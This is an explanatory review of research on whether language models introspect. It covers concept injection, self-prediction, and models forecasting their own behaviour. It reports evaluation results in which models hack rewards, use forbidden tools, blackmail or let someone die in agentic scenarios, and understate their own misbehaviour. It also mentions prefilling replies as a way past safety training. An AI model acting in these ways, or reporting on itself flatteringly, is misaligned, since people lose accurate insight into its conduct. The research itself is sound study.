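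Models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for self-knowledge to show, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers followed its own probabilities no more closely than they followed the probabilities of its near-twins or other members of its family. The probabilities of unrelated models matched its answers less closely, but the correlation was only 0.03 lower. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer for models to agree on.

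This is good evidence that these models had no special access to their own probabilities when asked about grammar. It's weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, who found that models showed little self-prediction without training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* involved no such training, and the only nearly identical models it compared were versions of two fairly small models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that had different starting numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the hypothesis of privileged access as a claim about what models can do "under appropriate elicitation", and asking them may not be enough.

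Training does not remove the problem of resemblance, though. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained five models to describe what the features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. They scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched reference descriptions. They also tested the models on whole activation vectors, which were not part of the training, and scored each description by how well it predicted when the vector would be active.

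| Model giving the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its assistant version | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70 | 21 |

Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a much larger model explained it, which they take as evidence of privileged access. But its predecessor explained it about equally well. Part of the advantage may also come from format, because the larger Llama and Qwen use vectors of a different length and needed an extra component to convert Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Training that component in advance raised the larger Llama's score on whole activations from 13 to 34. If a closely related model can explain a model's activations as well as the model itself can, the advantage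 comes from having similar weights, and a developer could use the related model instead.

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about models' explanations of their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict what it will do next. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. However, all the replacements came from outside the model's family, so explanations from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

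In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used mistakes and oddities in models' answers to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. They trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But when the researchers compared training on a model's own behaviour with training across models, they found no sign of privileged access. The models had apparently improved by learning what tends to influence language models in general.

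### An elephant, a poem and a thermometer

Some researchers think introspection shouldn't require privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They illustrate the definition with two examples from Google's Gemini models.

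In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. It said it had brainstormed, pictured the animals on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some of the other steps might loosely correspond to something in the network, such as activations representing features of elephants. But the most likely explanation is that Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work, so they do not consider its account introspection.

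The second example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The user sets it, and the model has no direct way to read it. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the model inferred the temperature from that style. Lindsey's criteria would exclude it, because the temperature influences the model's answer through text the model has already written.

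In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His body caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so his report meets the lightweight definition, but nobody would call this introspection.

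One definition of introspection requires a system to get information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation, and the system's process need not be perfect. The requirement has a practical reason, which is that asking the model has no benefit if an outside evaluator could learn the same thing from the same text with no more computation.

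They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) that were factual, crazy or of no specified kind. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers then showed each model's sentences to the other models. The model that had written a sentence was no better than the others at judging the temperature used for it.

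The first result shows that the models were judging style. The second is less informative because no model did better than chance, and models that are guessing will score about the same even if one has some access to itself that it isn't using. The older Gemini models were no longer available, and Comșa and Shanahan had picked one of them because its writing varied more with temperature. They also offered their examples as an illustration and made no claim about how often the inference succeeds. The dispute is mainly about which definition is useful, and the comparison with a third party is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model's report.

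The compute condition also affects the two-model test. Song and colleagues cite this test as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models with extra training. But if M1 predicts its answer by silently running the task, a third party with access to M1 could get the same answer by asking it the original question, using about as much computation, so M1 would have an advantage only over observers who cannot run it.

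### Four philosophical accounts of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what self-knowledge is in people. Singh and colleagues set out four accounts, which lead researchers to look for different things, so an experiment that would satisfy one philosopher may be irrelevant to another.

| Account | How a system knows its own state | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense (Armstrong, Lycan) | A monitoring process scans the state, much as the eyes scan a room | Reports that change with the state while the input stays the same, and a monitor that can fail while everything else works |
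| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | It has a thought about the state | An internal representation that is about the state and does not merely vary with it |
| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | It interprets itself the way it interprets others | Sound conclusions about itself, with the same kinds of mistake that it makes about others |
| Transparency (Byrne) | It considers the subject and not itself | Stated beliefs that match what it treats as true elsewhere |

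Self-interpretation would predict Nisbett and Wilson's results, since their subjects and observers made the same mistakes. The temperature example fits this account too. Comșa and Shanahan say their definition matches accounts of this kind, though they take no stand on how people introspect. On a self-interpretation account, doing only as well as a well-informed observer does not count against a model's self-reports.

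Outperforming an observer does not show that a model monitors itself, so claims that it has an inner sense or higher-order thoughts also require evidence from inside the network. Singh and colleagues criticize these stronger claims, which they think the phrase "introspective awareness" invites.

Transparency, the least familiar of the four, means answering a question about your beliefs by considering their subject instead of examining your mind. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky. A model asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can likewise consider the geography. A model asked about a sentence's grammar may also consider the sentence without consulting the probability it assigns to that sentence. If so, the mismatch that Song, Mahowald and Hu found would show that the model's judgements and probabilities differ, not that it is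 wrong about what it believes.

This procedure also works only for oneself. If you look at the sky to find out whether your neighbour expects rain, you learn what you expect. Similarly, in self-simulation, M1 can find out which country it would name by thinking of one, but M2 would only find out which country M2 would name. M1 could therefore know itself better than any observer that has to rely on examples of its behaviour, even if it has no way to observe its own internal states.

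## What models say they would do, and what they do

Self-simulation may help a model predict a single reply, but not its propensities, such as how often an assistant gives way to a mistaken user or an agent uses a forbidden tool. People who rely on AI systems most want to know about these propensities. Blandfort and Pawar used fifteen prediction methods to compare models' forecasts of such rates with their behavior on nine evaluations, including the sycophancy test.

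### Scoring a forecast of behaviour

| Evaluation | Behaviour counted | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | An MMLU subject |
| Capability | Answers an exam question correctly | An MMLU subject |
| Reward hacking | Picks an option it believes is wrong because it earns more points | An MMLU subject |
| DiscrimEval | Decides about a loan, job or parole differently for different demographic groups | A type of decision and a group |
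| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure | A task |
| τ²-bench, policy | Makes a booking change that the airline's rules forbid | A task |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Hands the airline's customer over to a human | A task |
| MASK | Asserts something it disbelieves when a prompt pressures it to | A topic and a style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets someone die | A combination of goal and threat |

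Blandfort and Pawar split each evaluation into *conditions* and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. A prediction method has to give a figure for every condition, and it is scored mainly on how well those figures correlate with the measured rates.

Suppose a model predicts that it will give way on 20% of law questions, 10% of history questions and 0% of physics questions, and it actually gives way on 50%, 30% and 10%. The correlation is 1, because the predictions rise and fall in step with the behaviour. But the predictions are 20 points too low on average, an error that Blandfort and Pawar report separately as *signed bias*. A method that predicts the same figure for every condition scores zero on correlation.

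Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because each measured rate comes from a limited number of trials. The researchers estimated the best achievable score, or *noise ceiling*, by simulating repeat measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between two of them. A correlation of 0.64 therefore gives a ceiling of 0.8. They excluded a model's results on an evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or if the behaviour never varied. GPT-5.5, for example, never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment scenarios, so there was no variation to predict.

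Some situations make the same behaviour likely in every model, so the researchers also tested predictions that did not use a model's answers about itself. They asked each model about "capable AI agents in general", and they checked how well a model's behaviour could be predicted from other models' answers about themselves and from other models' measured behaviour.

On the sycophancy test, for example, the researchers described the situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would abandon a correct answer. It said 0% for every subject, which earns no score. When they showed it the actual exam questions with the user's objection, its predictions correlated +0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models in each subject was a better predictor, correlating +0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

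### The answers fit other models just as well

These are the average correlations over all the models and evaluations:

| Information given | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's own | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's own | +0.19 |
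| The same rates, given to a separate analyst model | The first model's | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model's own | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | Each other model's own (answers averaged) | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the two questions did about equally well. The +0.35 is partly due to averaging many models' answers, which removes some of their random error. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

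In a separate check, a record of past behaviour was no more useful to the model that produced it than to other models. Six models each read their own record and those of the other five, and for each record predicted the rates not included in it. Their predictions correlated with actual behaviour at +0.24 for their own record and +0.25 for another model's.

Perhaps the models are so alike that they have little to know about themselves in particular. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's reliably measured variation the other models' behaviour leaves unexplained:

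$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8 would give a model-specific share of 44%. The measured share was only about 4% for exam performance, since models tend to find the same subjects hard. It was 76% on DiscrimEval, so a model with self-knowledge would have had plenty to report. But when models could see the exact items, they scored +0.26 on DiscrimEval whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

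The share was highest, at about 97%, for breaking the airline's rules. But this is a weaker test of self-knowledge because it had only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of what could be a long conversation.

The +0.53 correlation shows how much models have in common, but predicting a model's behaviour from other models is not a practical alternative to asking it, because someone must first test the others in the same situations. After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly with what it did (+0.12), mostly because of DiscrimEval and sycophancy. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the model may have noticed something about the items that the other models' average behaviour did not reflect.

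Another check found a trace of self-simulation. In the development data, the researchers asked models to predict how another, named model would do on particular exam questions. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own results (+0.28) than with the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model working on it, which affects its prediction regardless of which model the prediction is about. A model could therefore give an answer that reflects its own behaviour without recognising that it does.

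### The flattering bias

Models did give different estimates when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher. On PropensityBench, models almost always said they would never use the forbidden tool, but the ones that Blandfort and Pawar could score used it about 42% of the time.

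Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, removes much of the overall understatement but does not make individual estimates more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, estimates were off by an average of 25 points when models were asked about themselves and 27 points when they were asked about AI agents in general. On reward hacking, the more flattering answer was more accurate, as models underestimated their own rate by only 2 points on average but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31.

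Part of the difference may arise because models read "would you" as a request for a statement of policy, and a question about AI assistants as a request for an estimate. In a comparison on the same test items, models gave a figure of exactly 0% for themselves and a higher one for AI assistants in 27% of pairs, and did the reverse in 3%. One model wrote "I would not" about itself but predicted that a typical assistant would "heavily weight the user's confidence" and give way every time.

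The models might also know their tendencies but withhold them. To test this, the researchers used the *list experiment*, a method from survey research. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. Comparing its counts for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour estimates its rate of that behaviour, which the model never has to state. These estimates did not correlate with actual behaviour in six smaller models on four evaluations.

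Other approaches helped a little. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour gave a correlation of +0.22 overall, without requiring the model to state an unflattering figure. A slangy version of the question, with the reassurance that models do this all the time, raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation on PropensityBench from nothing to +0.47 but did not work on other models. Explaining what the test measured could increase denial. When told that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave an average estimate of zero for its own rate, down from 75%.

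### Larger models and further training

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports from the study's leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored only 0.02 higher than those from the smaller models. The uncertainty range is 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is possible. Where the leading models did predict better, they predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so they seemed to have learned more about AI assistants in general.

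Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about their own acquiescence gap by *fine-tuning* them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The gap is how much more often a model affirms that it has a trait when doing so means answering "yes" than when the question is reversed and doing so means answering "no". The researchers measured how often each model said yes to different families of questions and trained it to state those rates. Every model then predicted its own gap better on families left out of the training. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.76 to about 0.95.

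The training also changed the behaviour that the self-reports described, because the same weights produce both. Llama-3.3-70B's gap moved by an average of 27 points, so some of what the model had learned about itself was out of date. This change in behaviour also made the results on other tests harder to interpret. On DiscrimEval, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22, but other models' behaviour also predicted Llama's better, by 0.13. More than half of the gain therefore came from Llama behaving more like other models.

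The researchers trained models to predict features of their reply to a single prompt, as *Looking Inward* had done. This raised Llama's accuracy at the task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across conditions barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

### Watching the model instead

The most expensive method in the study was to observe the model in proxy scenarios, which GPT-5.5 wrote from the abstract description of each condition. The researchers used the rate of the behaviour in these scenarios to predict its rate in the real tests. The average correlation was only +0.14, worse than showing a model the exact items and asking it for a prediction. The behaviour was also less frequent in the proxies than in the real tests, by 11 points on average.

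The exception was agentic misalignment, where the proxies scored +0.56 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.68), compared with +0.30 for other models' behaviour and +0.19 for self-report. The result covers seven model configurations, since the other five never misbehaved. Blandfort and Pawar had kept this evaluation out of their development work, so they could not have tuned the method to it.

On agentic misalignment, the correlation fell to +0.27 when GPT-5.5 was given the real test prompts, which should have improved its scenarios. The researchers explain that it copied the form of the originals, an inbox full of emails, but not the pressure that made models misbehave. In the scenario where a model can let someone die, models behaved well on nearly all the copies, although their misconduct rates on the real test went as high as 85%. The scenarios GPT-5.5 had written from the short description presented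 the model's decision directly.

On average, the real prompts made no difference in the other evaluations. They had helped considerably in the development data, but that improvement was one of three outcomes the researchers had specified in advance that did not hold up in the final test.

### Traits that training planted

In other experiments, models seem to describe their own behaviour quite well. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without ever naming it. Some models learned to write insecure code, and others to take risky or cautious decisions. They then asked the models about these tendencies in conversations that contained no examples. A model trained on insecure code could answer, "The code I write is insecure".

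Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly with names from fiction, who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Each character had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and preferred whichever option had the higher total:

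$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight for attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for natural light and −80 for ceiling height. A bright condo with high ceilings scores 1 on both attributes, for a total of −20. A dim condo with low ceilings scores 0 on both, for a total of 0, so Macbeth chooses the dim condo if the two are otherwise alike.

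The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models how much weight the character gave each attribute. They used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character and report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
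|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reported by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural weights, after training in accurate reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The models also could not see any of their own choices when they answered. The information must therefore have been in the network.

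The model may have stored the weights as knowledge about Macbeth and reported them without inspecting how it makes Macbeth's decisions. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, and allow that training on the choices may also have trained them to report the weights correctly. They compared the fine-tuned models only with versions that had never seen the choices. Another model trained on the same examples, or a statistician with a list of them, might have reported the weights just as well.

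The natural weights are closer to what Blandfort and Pawar studied, because nobody planted them. But many people, or another model, could guess what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal, and the experiment did not control for this. The correlations of 0.46 and 0.40, and the improvement with training, could therefore arise even if models mostly report general knowledge.

Describing a planted trait is also easier in one respect, because it takes only one fact, such as that the model writes insecure code. Most of the questions in *Strangers to Themselves* require knowing in which situations a behaviour is more common. A model could correctly report that it writes insecure code without being able to report whether that code is worse for websites or for databases.

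A broad trait might be present each time the model runs, unlike a behaviour whose rate varies from one situation to another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models could sometimes report a trained behaviour even though the training had adjusted only a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations whatever the input. The same vector would also be added when the model answers a question about itself.

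If so, the self-description may be another effect of the training rather than a report on the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked self-descriptions and behaviour through two rounds of training. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models whether they were, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest.

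Fine-tuning on wrong trivia raised the models' average harmfulness from about 0.07 to 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their self-rated harmfulness from about 0.04 to 0.62. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79. However, a model that has become hostile might call itself evil for the same reason that it insults users, without having noticed anything about its behaviour. Asking it about other AI systems would help to test this, because a model that is only being hostile might call them evil too.

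After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell to 0.14, but their harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Of the three models, only the full-size one had largely recovered. A developer who asked the two smaller models whether the retraining had worked would have got a falsely reassuring answer.

Training can also change a model's behaviour without enabling the model to describe it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning taught a model to keep five ingredients out of its recipes, raising compliance from 4% to 90%. When asked to list its constraints, the model scored 0.16 out of 5, down from 0.48 before the training. Its verbal reports still predicted which ingredients it would avoid better than a classifier using its activations did, so it had some knowledge of the constraints even though it largely failed to list them on request.

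### Stated preferences and values

Several studies from 2026 test whether preferences that nobody deliberately gave a model predict its behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between two possible donation recipients at a time, from a set of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate. The rank correlation between a model's preferences and its advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

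This result is much stronger than anything in *Strangers to Themselves*, but choosing a favourite charity and recommending one are almost the same task. The result shows that the models' preferences are stable across conversations. Models with similar preferences would predict one another's advice too, so the result doesn't show that each model knows its own preferences. Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies of this kind lack a baseline that leaves out the model under test.

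The link between models' preferences and their behavior weakened when the task was further from the original question. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two of the five models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, and one did slightly worse. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Preferences had no detectable effect on performance in longer tasks with tools, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

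Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when promised an outcome they prefer. They ranked outcomes by seven models' choices, then promised a model either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. AI judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. So a model may consistently say it prefers one outcome without working any harder to bring it about.

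The specificity of the question also matters. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a general personality questionnaire with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They gave both to 11 models in many settings and checked whether a model's answers varied with its behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while answers to the personality questionnaire had almost none.

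When the questions and the task are in the same conversation, though, the model can read its earlier answers and act accordingly. When Kocielnik and colleagues put them in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. It remained for honesty and implicit bias, where the models' behaviour was more stable between conversations. For implicit bias, however, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in the shared conversations produced more of them.

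All these studies look for patterns within each model, but a buyer choosing between models needs to know whether one that calls itself cautious is more cautious than its competitors. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. People then rated samples of the models' replies.

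The models answered the questionnaire consistently, but their answers barely correlated with people's ratings of them (0.09 on average). The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40. For caution it was −0.14, even though people's ratings were most reliable on that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

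Contreras also had three AI models judge the replies. On how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The study covered only 25 models, so the difference is suggestive at best. If it is real, a developer who validated the questionnaire with AI judges alone would wrongly conclude that the models had described themselves well.

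## Detecting changes to internal states

A fine-tuned model may correctly describe its own code as insecure, but researchers can't easily tell which internal state, if any, the description depends on. *Concept injection* avoids this problem because researchers create the state themselves. They add the vector for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects a change. The prompt stays the same, so a consistent change in the model's answers must come from the change in its activations.

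### How concept injection works

Lindsey used the method on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Each trial had four steps:

1. **Make the vector.** Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same for 100 other words, average the results and subtract the average. The remainder roughly represents what is particular to bread.
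2. **Add it.** Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at that layer. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model writes its answer.
3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. **Count.** A hit is a coherent answer that reports an injected thought, names the right concept and reports the thought before mentioning the concept. A false alarm is a report of an injected thought when there was none.

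In symbols, the second step replaces the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$ and $\alpha$ is the strength.

The rule about order excludes cases where a model works out the answer from its own words. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. It could have done so just by noticing the odd word in its reply, as any reader could.

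The yes-or-no question is meant to test the last of Lindsey's four criteria, that the model registers a state before putting it into words. An urge to say "bread" should not by itself make a model report tampering, so a correct answer seems to require some internal record that the state is unusual. Lindsey acknowledges that he has not shown such a record directly. He calls the ability "functional" introspective awareness, meaning that he defines it by what the report depends on and makes no claim about subjective experience.

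### How often Claude noticed

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best setting, which for Opus 4.1 was a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so 20% is about ten hits. Choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results somewhat inflates the figure. The other production models did worse, and the more capable ones among them were not clearly better than the rest. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials.

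An injection has to be the right strength for the model to detect it. The model usually doesn't report a weak injection, and a strong one dominates its reply. With a strong vector for "dust", the model described seeing a speck of dust, and at still higher strengths it wrote nonsense. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Vectors of random numbers had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

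Posttraining also affected performance. Base models gave many false alarms, and none had a hit rate above its false-alarm rate. Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, but the versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had hit rates significantly above their false-alarm rates.

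The explanation in the prompt helped too. When Lindsey left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### Text, planted replies and silent thoughts

An injected vector might simply make the model misread its prompt, as if it contained the word "bread". To check, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly". He then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Every model did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since a model can represent the text and the more abstract concept in different layers. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction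 "Answer immediately".

Another experiment involved words that the model had not chosen. People using a model's programming interface can write the start of its reply, called a *prefill*. This is a common way to get past safety training. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled "bread" as its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident.

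He then repeated this, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. The vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the bread vector after the planted reply did not have this effect. The model seems to compare a reply with what it had represented beforehand, and not only with the text. Its answer depended on an internal state, as introspection requires, but was false because the experimenter had altered that state.

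Lindsey also tested whether models can control a representation on request. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for aquariums. The match was closer than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but even in that case their activations usually matched the aquarium vector more closely than the vectors for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling them to think about it.

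All the models could do this, and the older ones often showed a larger difference. In Opus 4.1, the trace faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection. The prompt also names the target, so the model may be using the same mechanisms it uses to write about a topic. Aoki and colleagues did not tell models what they were supposed to control, and found only small and inconsistent effects.

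### A push towards "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Once it had said yes, the vector would push it to name the right concept, and the trial would count as a hit. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not make the model say yes more often.

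But counting answers can miss such a bias. *Introspection or Entropy*, a post about open-source replications, reports that injection raises the score for "yes" even on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", and that the same rise can have a small or large effect on the answers depending on how likely "yes" was to begin with. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the model would otherwise say yes 0.01% of the time, the rate rises to only 0.2%, and a researcher would not notice. Starting from 2%, it rises to 29%. A model with a 2% false-alarm rate has about a 13% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so Lindsey's controls make a general bias less likely but do not rule it out.

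This explanation seems to be correct for small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the two kinds of question in Llama-3.1-8B at many layers and strengths. "Yes" answers rose no more on the injection question than on factual questions. According to the paper, much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may be different.

The evidence from larger models is more favourable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection lowered the odds of "yes" on factual questions whose answer is no. But when the question was about the injection itself, injecting in the middle layers raised the odds of "yes", often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model answered no.

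However, Qwen did give false answers to questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one setting where it detected injections well, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes 16% of the time when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the remaining layers, it said yes more often to the real question than to any of the controls, so a bias toward saying yes explains some but not all of the apparent detections.

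### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald mainly argue that models can detect that something has changed but not identify what. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and named the injected concept in 13.9%. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even without "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the concept, injecting "ocean" would probably produce guesses such as "river".

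Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming without changing detection much:

- They made the model's earlier reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." before asking about an injection of bread. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
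- They counted the words before each guess. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the model detects something unusual through an internal signal, and that the vector then pushes it towards the right word as it writes. If the push is too weak, the model outputs "apple". Nisbett and Wilson's students did much the same when they filled a gap in their self-knowledge with a plausible answer. This conclusion is consistent with Lindsey, who also thinks that detection is the part that needs explaining, but it means that a correctly named concept adds little to the evidence for introspection.

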